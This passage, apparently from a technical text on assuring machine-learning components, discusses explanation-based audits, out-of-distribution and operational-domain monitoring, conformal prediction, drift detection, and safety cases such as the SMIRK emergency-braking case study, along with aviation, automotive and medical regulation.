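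A defender of explanations could reply that most of these experiments tested the wrong task, because people without special training in how models fail had to judge one output at a time. Assessors who approve a system can study hundreds of outputs, learn which shortcuts are common and run the model again on altered inputs. Jabbour and colleagues' participants were medical experts, but each saw only three cases with biased predictions.

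This is a good objection, because weak evidence from single cases can add up. Suppose an assessor finds 20% of a faulty model's explanations suspicious and 5% of a sound model's. The assessor can learn very little from one explanation. But if they review 100 independent cases and reject any model with at least 12 suspicious explanations, they will miss about 1% of faulty models and wrongly reject fewer than 1% of sound ones.

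More cases don't help if the explanations look equally suspicious for both models. This was a problem in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, where heat maps marked an artificial tag whether or not the network relied on it. More cases also don't help if the assessor sees the highlighted bone but doesn't realise that it is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

Assessors can also systematically compare a model's correct and incorrect predictions. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends finding the features that contribute most to each group of predictions and checking how those features differ. It warns that the same features may dominate both groups.

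There is little direct evidence on whether explanations help auditors. The four teams that audited a language model for Marks, Treutlein and colleagues mostly succeeded, but they combined sparse autoencoders with other techniques, so the result doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed. Participants in a study by Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues had trouble interpreting groups of errors. Dreyer and colleagues found real faults in their melanoma network, but they had developed the auditing tool themselves and did not compare their audit with one by people without the tool.

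Researchers seldom test explanations on people. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) cites a conference paper titled *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*.

Researchers could test directly whether explanations help by giving auditors a mixture of sound models and models with planted faults. All the auditors could see the test results and run the models, but only half would receive explanations. The researchers would compare how many faults each group found and how many sound models it wrongly rejected. If explanations raised the detection rate from 50% to 70%, the experiment would need about 90 audits of faulty models in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, so four teams are far too few to measure such an effect.

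A developer can run a smaller version of this test for a particular safety case. Jia and colleagues, for example, could have trained some networks on deliberately flawed data, mixed those networks' feature rankings with the ranking from their own network, and asked clinicians to judge them all without knowing which was which. If the clinicians rejected 18 of 20 flawed rankings, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would be 68% to 99%. They would also have to accept most rankings from sound networks, since clinicians who rejected everything would detect every fault. The result would apply only to faults like the planted ones, but it would give the safety case a measured error rate for the clinicians' judgement.

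## Detecting when conditions leave the specified domain

Tests, proofs and audits support claims about a model only under stated conditions, and the system can encounter different conditions in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) therefore treats every safety claim as conditional on the operational design domain (ODD). Engineers add a runtime monitor to check whether the model is still operating in conditions where it can be relied on.

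When the monitor detects a problem, it must trigger a response. Suppose an air taxi uses a camera to check that nobody is standing on its landing site. The monitor can warn the pilot, hand them control, or discard the network's output and switch to a simpler procedure such as hovering or flying to another site. A handover takes time, so the warning has to come before the aircraft reaches the limit of the ODD. If the ODD ends at 50 metres, the aircraft climbs at 2 metres a second and the pilot needs 10 seconds to take over, the monitor has to give the warning at 30 metres.

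### Three things to watch

A monitor can track the parameters of the operational design domain (ODD), how similar the inputs are to the training data, or the model's own uncertainty. Hodge and colleagues give examples from a traffic-sign detector for European cars that show why one check is not enough. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training data may contain too few examples. Even with enough data, the network may fail to learn a sign because its training settings were poorly chosen. Satellite positioning would show that the car is in China, but not that the network never learned a European sign.

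An input can also fail a check without causing an error. Many photographs in ImageNet show several objects, so a network's choice of label is often uncertain. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such photographs produce high uncertainty even though they come from the same source as the training data.

### Flight tests of an ODD monitor

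*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of monitoring at the German Aerospace Center, with a drone in place of an air taxi. A network on board searched images from a downward-facing camera for mannequins representing people. Its ODD covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres a second and camera angles within 10° of vertical, inside a fixed area of the airfield. The monitor calculated the drone's height above ground by subtracting the mapped terrain height from the altitude measured by satellite positioning.

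The team made twelve flights, half of them deliberately outside the ODD, for example at 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45°. They labelled a random sample of 587 of the 6,993 images.

| | All flights | Within the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Share of detections that were people (precision) | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Share of people detected (recall) | 0.51 | 0.87 |

The chosen ranges clearly mattered for this network. The gain depends on how many flights were outside those ranges, so it would probably be smaller in ordinary operation. Even within the ODD, the network missed 13% of the people in the images.

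On the last flight, the researchers stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. A check of the planned height, speed and camera angle would have missed the fault, because all three were in range. The images' brightness, saturation and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) also looked normal. But the edge measure never exceeded 0.01, whereas it was at least 0.1 in the comparison images. A simple threshold on this measure would have caught the fault, though images with a milder blur might be harder to separate from normal ones.

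When the monitor rejects images, a warning light comes on and a counter shows how many it has rejected in the last 30 seconds. The pilot still sees the camera picture and can abort the flight. The researchers had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) describes a plan, in a follow-up project, to generate both the monitor and simulated tests at the edges of the ODD from one formal description.

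Checking each condition against its own range misses combinations that are forbidden even though each value is permitted. A monitor could catch these with explicit rules or the kernel-based ODD. A monitor can also use a graded score instead of a yes-or-no limit. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a monitor for automated parking that feeds measurements of light, rain and fog into a probability model, which continuously updates its confidence in the object detector. The result depends on how well engineers have estimated the effect of each condition.

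### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

No sensor measures whether an image contains an unfamiliar kind of object. Researchers therefore calculate a score from the network itself and flag an input as out-of-distribution if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the softmax confidence. If the network gives answer $c$ the raw score $f_c(x)$, then

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}, \qquad \text{confidence} = \max_c\, p(c \mid x)$$

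Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 94%, and so do scores of −1, −4 and −5, because only the differences between scores count. The confidence therefore measures how much better one known answer fits than the others, and it can be high even when all of them fit badly. Li and colleagues give the example of a network trained on cats and dogs that confidently classifies an aeroplane as one of the two.

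Another score measures distance in feature space. Let $e(x)$ be the activations just before the output, $\mu_c$ their average for training images of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how much they normally vary. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, in its squared form, is

$$d(x) = \min_c\, (e(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e(x)-\mu_c)$$

If two uncorrelated features have variances of 1 and 4, a deviation of 2 in each gives a distance of 4/1 + 4/4 = 5. The feature that normally varies less contributes more to the distance. This method works only if the network has features that distinguish the new input. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether this distance could detect dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs.

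Engineers can also train $M$ networks with different seeds and measure their disagreement:

$$\text{disagreement} = H\Big(\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\Big) - \tfrac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c)$$

If two networks both give pneumonia a probability of 50%, the disagreement is 0 and the image is probably just ambiguous. If one is certain of pneumonia and the other is certain there is none, the disagreement is 0.69. D'Amour and colleagues found that retrained copies can behave differently under new conditions, which is a reason to expect this score to work. However, Li and colleagues point out that disagreement shrinks as the training data grow, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. The networks can also agree on a wrong answer.

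### Benchmark results

Researchers test these scores on "far" inputs, such as pictures of textures for a network that recognises objects, and on "near" inputs, such as similar-looking objects of a kind absent from the training data. The table shows results from *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) for networks trained on ImageNet. The AUC measures how well each score separates outside inputs from normal ones. The error columns give the share of one group (normal or outside) that is misclassified when the threshold is set to classify 95% of the other group correctly.

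| Score | Near: AUC | Near: error | Far: AUC | Far: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.76 | 66% | 0.85 | 51% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.55 | 85% | 0.74 | 63% |
| Distance to nearest training images | 0.71 | 71% | 0.90 | 34% |
| SCALE, which adjusts the activations first | 0.81 | 60% | 0.97 | 17% |
| The paper's own method | 0.79 | 66% | 0.95 | 22% |

Near inputs are still difficult for newer systems that combine images and text. The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) had an error of 18% on textures and 61% on one set of near inputs.

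The ranking of detectors also depends on the network. On a vision transformer, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUC of 0.79 on near inputs, compared with 0.74 for softmax confidence. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they were trained, and found that no detector was best for all of them. Training methods that raised accuracy above the standard level tended to make detection slightly worse.

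Their results also show that softmax confidence partly detects the network's mistakes. It separated inputs from outside the domain from correctly classified normal inputs with an AUC of 0.91, but from misclassified normal inputs with an AUC of only 0.68. Distance to the nearest training images gave AUCs of 0.89 and 0.84. These benchmarks count low confidence on a misclassified normal input as a failure, but in an aircraft it could be a useful warning.

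Training the network with an extra "anything else" class helps only if the examples of that class resemble the outside inputs that turn up later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outside examples. It then rejected bottles and cans but struggled with hamsters and mice. Engineers therefore have to test a detector on their own model with outside inputs that could plausibly occur. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests leaving one or more classes out of the training data and using them for the test.

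### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction uses a model's uncertainty differently. It returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a stated probability. The split version works as follows:

1. Engineers set aside $n$ labelled examples that they did not use for training.
2. For each one, they calculate a score that is high when the model does badly, such as $s(x,y) = 1 - p(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the correct answer.
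3. They choose an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold $q$.
4. For a new input, they return every answer whose score is at most $q$.

With 99 examples and a miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.8, the set contains every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%. An X-ray with probabilities of 70% for pneumonia, 25% for heart failure and 5% for lung disease would get the first two. The guarantee is

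$$\Pr(y \in C(x)) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $C(x)$ is the set. It holds if the new example is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every order of the 100 examples is equally likely. The new score then has the same chance of taking any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it is among the lowest 90 with a probability of 90%. (Ties can only raise this probability.) The model can be poor, in which case the sets become large.

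*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) identifies this ranking step as the point where the proof fails without exchangeability, and gives an example in which coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer, falls to zero. This failure can occur even when the inputs stay the same, if developers change the model's configuration after calibration.

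If the new inputs follow a distribution $Q$, the coverage becomes the share of new scores at or below the old threshold (*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, 2026). For example, if the model gives the right diagnosis a probability below 20% in 35% of cases at another hospital, the coverage there is 65%, although the sets are still labelled "90%". A shift can also raise coverage. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), coverage rose from 90.0% to 94.6% because more of the new inputs came from a region where the outcome was easier to predict.

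Even without a shift, the coverage guarantee holds only on average over all inputs. In one example in *CLEAR* (2025), a standard method with a 90% target covered at most about 70% of cases in an outlying region. If more inputs come from that region later, overall coverage falls.

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) used the COVID-19 pandemic as a real-world test. It calibrated models for eight supply-chain tasks on data from February to July 2020 and tested them on later data. Coverage ranged from 12% to 100%, against a target of 90%. In the worst cases, the models became more confident as they became less accurate, so a monitor that flagged only larger prediction sets could have missed the problem.

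### Three monitors on one landing system

Dario and colleagues combined all three kinds of monitoring on a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the permitted approach. An input monitor compared each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edges with those of the training images. A model monitor checked whether the network's values just before the output resembled those for correct detections in training.

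They counted an answer as wrong if the network missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or marked one where there was none. The last column is calculated from their results, and the others are shares of all test images.

| Monitor | Wrong answers caught | Wrong answers let through | Right answers rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
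| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Using the monitors together makes the answers they accept only slightly more reliable than answers given without monitoring. Together they catch 48% of the errors, about twice as many as any one alone, and the paper therefore emphasises that they complement each other. But they also reject 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would catch about 41% of the errors.

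The ODD monitor is still useful here because it keeps the system within the conditions that its safety case covers. However, the network was wrong on 22% of the images outside the permitted approach and 20% of those inside, a much smaller difference than in the German flight tests. A model may therefore not start to fail at the limit of its ODD, even if the evidence supporting it ends there.

Dario and colleagues then added fog, blur, noise and excessive brightness to the images. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The input monitor rejected every image, while the model monitor caught only 6% of the errors. Under the weakest noise, the input monitor still rejected nearly every image, although the network was right on 68%. With medium frosted-glass blur, the network's error rate rose to 39%, but the input monitor rejected only 19% of the images, the same share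 as without blur. They conclude that the monitors reject too many good images to be used in safety-critical systems.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a much better detector can produce mostly false alarms if outside inputs are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of outside inputs and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones, and 1 input in 1,000 is outside. Out of a million inputs, 1,000 are outside and the detector flags 950 of them. It also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 normal inputs. Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms are right, or 1.9%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is outside, the detector catches a share $t$ of them and it flags a share $f$ of normal inputs, then

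$$\Pr(\text{outside} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag only about 1 in 1,000 normal inputs. Benchmarks leave out this calculation because AUC doesn't depend on how common out-of-domain inputs are. Krumpl and colleagues treat the proportion of out-of-domain inputs in use as unknown. At the drone network's maximum rate of 15 images a second, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 45 false alarms a minute.

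A monitor can use several images to decide whether to warn the pilot. Suppose it warns only if it flags at least four of five successive images, and 1 in 1,000 groups of five is outside the domain. If its errors on successive images are independent, it warns for 97.7% of the groups outside the domain and only 3 in 100,000 of those inside it, so about 97% of its warnings are correct.

However, successive images can fail together, as with the No Entry signs. Suppose that in 1% of normal groups, an unusual but harmless pattern on the ground triggers the detector in all five images. The monitor then gives a false alarm in at least 1% of normal groups, and only about 9% of its alarms are correct. If all five results are always the same, the share of correct alarms falls back to 1.9%.

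Repeated observations help most when their errors have different causes. A second camera mounted elsewhere would not share the first camera's dirty lens, and an altimeter can show that the aircraft is too high regardless of the image. Waiting for more observations delays the response, which matters little for a dirty lens in cruise but a great deal just before landing. A system can begin with a less disruptive response, such as taking more images, and abort the landing only if the evidence persists.

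### Slow drift and late labels

Some changes are too gradual for any single input to look unusual. A camera mounting can loosen over months, or a hospital can begin to treat older patients. To detect such drift, engineers compare a recent batch of inputs with a reference batch. One common measure, the population stability index, divides the inputs into groups and compares their original shares $p_i$ with their recent shares $q_i$:

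$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

If night-time images rise from 10% to 30%, the index is 0.2 ln(0.3/0.1) − 0.2 ln(0.7/0.9), or 0.27. According to Lee, the conventional threshold for a significant change is 0.1.

A change in the inputs does not necessarily harm the model. In Lee's study, this index and two other tests detected a shift in all eight tasks, but their results hardly correlated with the loss of coverage, which ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points. Lee found that the top feature's share of SHAP importance was a better warning sign before deployment. Models that depended heavily on one feature tended to lose more coverage, although one of the five with a share above 40% lost almost none. The relation was much weaker for neural networks.

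Engineers need labels to confirm that the error rate has risen, and labels often arrive late. If a network predicts how long a bearing will last, the true lifetime may not be known for years. In the meantime, engineers can track the inputs, the model's confidence and how often it gives each answer, and ask experts to label a small random sample.

As the real outcomes arrive, a cumulative sum can detect a rise in errors. Suppose an error rate of 5% is acceptable and engineers want to detect a rise to 10%. They start a running total at zero, add 0.93 for each error and subtract 0.07 for each right answer, never letting the total fall below zero. On average, these steps lower the total by about 0.02 per case at a 5% error rate and raise it by about 0.03 at 10%. With an alarm threshold of 4, detecting the rise takes about a hundred cases. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer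 delay.

If the system handles ten cases a day and labels take 30 days, the alarm comes about 40 days after the change. By then the model has handled 400 cases and made about 40 errors instead of 20. Engineers also have to avoid counting labels too early, because bearings that fail soon produce labels before those that last. The first outcomes from a new batch can therefore make the model look worse or better than it is. Comparing only batches in which nearly all the outcomes are known is safer.

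Once engineers confirm harmful drift, they can restrict the ODD, repair the sensor or retrain the model. In Lee's study, retraining recovered about 19 percentage points of coverage, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A retrained model needs new tests, a new conformal calibration and new thresholds for any monitor that uses the model's confidence or features.

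## Combining the evidence into an assurance argument

Test results, proofs, explanations and monitors each support a different statement about a model. An authority approving a system needs to know whether this evidence together justifies the conclusion that the system is safe enough for its job. Developers set out the reasoning in an assurance argument, also called a safety case.

### The parts of an argument

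An argument starts from a claim about the whole component. Developers split the claim into smaller ones until they have evidence for each. A stop-sign detector for a self-driving car gives these examples:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector meets its safety requirements everywhere in its ODD |
| Strategy | Argue separately about how developers built the detector and how it works once it is in the car |
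| Evidence | Results on test images that the developers never saw |
| Assumption | Engineers gave the detector the right safety requirements |

Anyone who rejects the assumption can reject the claim, even if every test result is correct. The assumption therefore needs its own support, which here belongs in the safety case for the whole car.

Most developers draw the argument as a diagram in a standard notation, and many start from a template with blanks for the details of their system. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous.

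### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides such templates and sets out six stages of work for filling them in. The figures below come from Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign example.

1. Scoping. Engineers start from the safety requirements for the car and work out what the detector must do. It has to detect a stop sign in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of it, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of images, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
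2. Requirements. Engineers translate these demands into measures that suit a trained model. Here they require an average precision of at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, light and damage to the sign.
3. Data. The team works out what data the requirements call for and collects three separate sets, for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. Learning. Developers train many candidates, compare them on the internal test data, and hand over one model with a log of the reasons for their choices.
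5. Verification. People who did not develop the model test it on the verification data and, where they can, prove properties of it. They might report how much fog the detector tolerates before it falls below 0.90.
6. Deployment. Engineers install the model and repeat the tests on the car's own computer, which may store the parameters less precisely. They also plan how to monitor the model in use.

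Each stage produces one part of the argument, and engineers who find a problem at any stage may have to return to an earlier one. Paterson and colleagues describe a decision-support system for prostate cancer that correctly identified cancer in a sample but marked too little of the tissue. Nobody had listed this hazard during design, so the team had to revise the hazard analysis that the first stage depends on.

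The second stage is easy to get wrong because average precision combines missed and false detections into one score. A detector that finds 90% of signs with no false alarms, but never finds the other 10%, scores 0.90. It meets the translated requirement but fails the original one, which was 95%. Developers therefore have to show that any model above the threshold also satisfies the first-stage requirements. Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise measures among the open questions.

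### SMIRK's domain and requirements

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system. The researchers believe it is the first full application of AMLAS by people who did not invent the method. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

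The ODD is deliberately small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, by day, in clear weather and with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, standing still or moving in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a neural network that draws a box around any pedestrian. A guard then checks whether the boxed image resembles the training data. The guard is an autoencoder, a second network that compresses the boxed image to 1,024 numbers and then reconstructs it. Because it learned to do this on the training images, a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar object. SMIRK brakes only if the first network detects a pedestrian and the guard accepts the boxed image.

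The team identified two hazards, both of which may be fatal. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, although the driver can still brake. It could also brake for something harmless, which the team calls ghost braking, and the driver can't counteract that. The guard is there to prevent ghost braking.

### SMIRK's data and test results

The simulator offered eight human figures, and the team recorded each one in 616 scenarios that varied the figure's speed, direction and distance. They divided the data by figure. The training data contained two men and a woman, with cylinders as examples of other objects. The verification data contained a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, plus cubes and pyramids. Engineers from another company ran the verification.

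This is a stricter test than one on new images of familiar figures, but the 208,884 images in the verification set show only three people, so they provide little evidence about how the network would respond to other people.

The table compares the results with the requirements as the team wrote them.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | Network and guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
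| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

(The percentages in the first two rows are shares of all images, a few per cent of which show no pedestrian.)

The guard rejected every cube and pyramid. Most of the few remaining false detections were badly placed boxes around distant children, and braking for those children would have been right.

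The team also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, chosen so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. SMIRK did not brake in any of the 13 scenarios with simple shapes. Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets its safety requirements in its ODD.

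### The weakest link

The last row of the table contradicts that conclusion. The requirement is that, in 99% of five-image sequences, the component misses a pedestrian in no more than one image. The test allowed 3% of sequences to fail instead of 1%, so a failure rate of 2.3% counted as a pass. Without the guard, the component meets this requirement but makes too many false detections, so neither version meets all the requirements as written.

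The results for each figure show where the misses come from:

| Pedestrian | Images | Missed by network alone | Missed with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 67,569 | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 67,609 | 54 | 2,600 |

Borg and colleagues discuss the child, but with the guard in use, 93% of the cases where the child was missed occurred more than 80 metres away, outside the ODD, where a child fills only a few pixels. The results for the construction worker are a more serious problem. They appear under the label "males", which hides that he is the only man in the verification data. The guard presumably rejects him because his work clothes look unlike anything in its training pictures.

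All the misses the guard added were within 50 metres. The three figures followed the same routes, so each appears in about 29,000 images at that range. The component missed the construction worker in about 9% of his images, which is above the 7% limit. This failure isn't visible in the average of 3.2% or listed in the team's log of known errors.

These misses also cluster: 2.3% of five-image sequences contain two or more, compared with about 0.4% if misses were independent. Clustering matters more because SMIRK never rechecks a rejected object, so one wrong rejection leaves the braking to the driver for the rest of the encounter. The tests of the whole system could easily have failed to reveal this, because only four of the 25 scenarios used the construction worker. If the guard rejected him on 9% of approaches, all four would still succeed 69% of the time.

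The guard is therefore the weakest part of the argument. It is the main evidence against ghost braking, but it also causes 94% of the missed pedestrians within 50 metres. The deployment part of the argument includes the guard again, as the mechanism that handles errors in use, but omits the errors the guard introduces.

The evidence that the system avoids ghost braking is also limited. Nothing appears in the simulator unless somebody scripts it, so the tests contain no animals, bushes or road signs. Borg and colleagues list this lack of variety among the project's main lessons.

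The team could retrain the guard with pictures of people in work clothes or make it less strict. Either change would require new verification data with previously unused figures, since the construction worker would no longer be an independent test. Excluding road workers from the ODD would repair the argument formally but not in practice, because a driver can't know whether there are any around the next bend.

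### Reasons to doubt a step

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a step in an argument a defeater. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which remove the support for a claim without showing that it is false.

The construction worker's results rebut the claim that SMIRK detects pedestrians whatever their appearance. Whether a failing slice rebuts a claim depends on how developers word the claim. SMIRK's limit of 7% applies to all pedestrians within 50 metres together, and the component meets it. But the team also required that appearance not matter, and a result of 9% for one figure and close to zero for another is hard to reconcile with that.

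A shortcut usually undercuts an assurance argument: the evidence remains true but no longer supports the claim. The pneumonia network had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled images from two hospitals, but it could get most of that score by recognising the hospital. The score is therefore no reason to expect similar performance at a third hospital. The network might still do well there, but somebody has to test it.

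In a safety case, explanations are probably more useful as a source of defeaters than as support for a claim, because heat maps can look sensible even when the network is faulty. If an explanation points to a shortcut, engineers should test for it with an experiment, such as covering the metal token and counting the changed answers. If no answers change, they can record the doubt and the result that removed it.

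Evidence can remove a doubt only if it doesn't depend on the thing in doubt. If an assessor suspects that the test images are unrepresentative, a slice analysis, heat map or robustness proof based on those images can't remove that doubt. Testing the model on a hundred labelled images from the site where it will be used would do more to address it.

A short list of defeaters may only mean that nobody looked hard. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations, can help check this by estimating how many problems reviewers missed. Borg and colleagues used it when reviewing their specifications. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 problems and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's problems, so a reasonable guess is that the second found half of all problems and the total is 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain.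 The estimate is too low if some problems are hard for everybody to see. SMIRK's reviewers all came from organisations that took part in the project, so they may have missed the same problems.

### Whether to put a number on confidence

An authority wants to know how confident it can be in the top claim. Some researchers propose calculating this confidence from the assessors' confidence in each step, for instance with a network of conditional probabilities. A number would make it easier to compare arguments and see which step most needs more evidence.

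Combining an assessor's confidence in each step of an argument is difficult because the result depends on how the doubts are related, which assessors rarely know. Suppose an argument has 20 steps that must all hold, and an assessor is 95% confident in each. Confidence in the whole argument could then be anywhere from zero to 95%. It is 36% (0.95²⁰) if the doubts are independent, as high as 95% if they all have a single cause, such as an unrepresentative dataset, and zero if no two steps can fail together.

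In *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017), Graydon and Holloway showed that these techniques can produce implausible results. They found little evidence that any of the techniques would be trustworthy in practice, because proponents mostly relied on illustrative examples instead of experiments. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) puts more weight on searching for defeaters until no credible one remains, and on stating which doubts are left.

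Assessors have to make some judgements of confidence. For example, the starting confidence in conservative Bayesian inference has to come from an argument about how the system was built. It seems best to give numbers where they come from samples, as with SMIRK's miss rates, and to show how the conclusion would change if a judgement were too optimistic. A single percentage for the whole argument would hide a problem like the one with the construction worker.

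### What the rules ask for

Aviation's rules for machine learning are still in draft. EASA published its first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 to apply the European Union's AI Act to aviation. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September.

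A second proposal will adapt these general requirements to particular fields of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned it for 2026, but it had not yet appeared when Ryan wrote in September.

The technical standard is also unfinished. EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, is writing it jointly with SAE International as ED-324 and ARP6983. The EUROCAE working group's page, *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due by 30 June 2027.

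In the meantime, EASA suggests that authorities hold early, non-binding talks with applicants. Its suggested questions follow the structure of a safety case. They include where the operational domain ends, what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions, and how the operator will detect a loss of performance after release.

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It calls for an assurance argument for the AI system and complements the standards on faults (ISO 26262) and on hazards that arise without a fault (ISO 21448). A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a step below a full international standard, and carmakers follow it voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it. Paterson and colleagues list ISO/PAS 8800 among the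 guidance that AMLAS has supported.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices that use machine learning under its general rules for devices and issues additional, non-binding guidance. Under its December 2024 guidance, a manufacturer can submit a plan that describes changes to be made after approval, such as retraining on new data, along with the tests each new version must pass and the risks involved. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This suits trained models because retraining can invalidate earlier evidence, and the plan specifies in advance how to replace it. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA also recommended that manufacturers report performance for different groups of patients and explain how they will monitor the device in use.

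### Approval before the evidence is complete

One objection to approving systems on such arguments is that the evidence is incomplete, so part of the testing takes place on public roads. This objection is strong for driving, because Kalra and Paddock's test would require 275 million miles without a death, and no developer can drive that far before the first release.

Regulators can reply that if they waited for complete evidence, they would never approve anything, including systems that would save lives. They can instead limit the domain, so that there is less to show, and require monitoring after release to check whether the assumptions still hold. EASA asks for evidence in proportion to the risk and insists that introducing AI must not lower safety expectations.

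The risk to the public depends on how quickly use expands. If a fleet has driven 10 million miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on its death rate is about 3 in 10 million miles, or 27 times the American average. If the developer doubles the total distance in the next stage, the evidence so far can't rule out an average of three deaths during that stage. If the next stage adds only a tenth of the distance already driven, the figure falls to 0.3. At that pace the fleet would need 35 stages to reach 275 million miles, and the calculation assumes that neither the software nor the roads change.

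Monitoring also has to detect the failures that matter. A driver will notice and may complain if a car with a system like SMIRK brakes for no reason, but if the guard rejects a construction worker and the driver brakes in time, nobody may learn that the system failed. A developer who relies on monitoring after release therefore has to record such encounters, for example by saving the camera images whenever a driver brakes hard and the system does not, and have people check the images for missed pedestrians.

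## General-purpose models with open-ended use

SMIRK's developers chose the emergency braking system's one job and the one setting it works in, but a company that sells a language model does not choose what the model will be used for or where. The same model may summarise patient records, draft contracts and write code. It may also work as an agent, using software tools to carry out tasks by itself.

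The generalisation error depends on a distribution of inputs and on a loss that defines a mistake. For a general-purpose model, each deployment $d$ has its own versions of both:

$$R_d = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_d}\,[\ell_d(x, f_d(x))]$$

The loss $\ell_d$ varies across deployments because an invented detail may improve a short story, but in a medical record it could kill someone. The function $f_d$ also varies because each deployer adds instructions, documents and tools that change the model's answers, so two customers of the same model run different ML components. Users can also change the distribution $P_d$ at any time by finding new uses for the product. The model's developer can supply evidence, but only someone who knows the deployment can show that the model is adequate for it.

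### Why one average misleads

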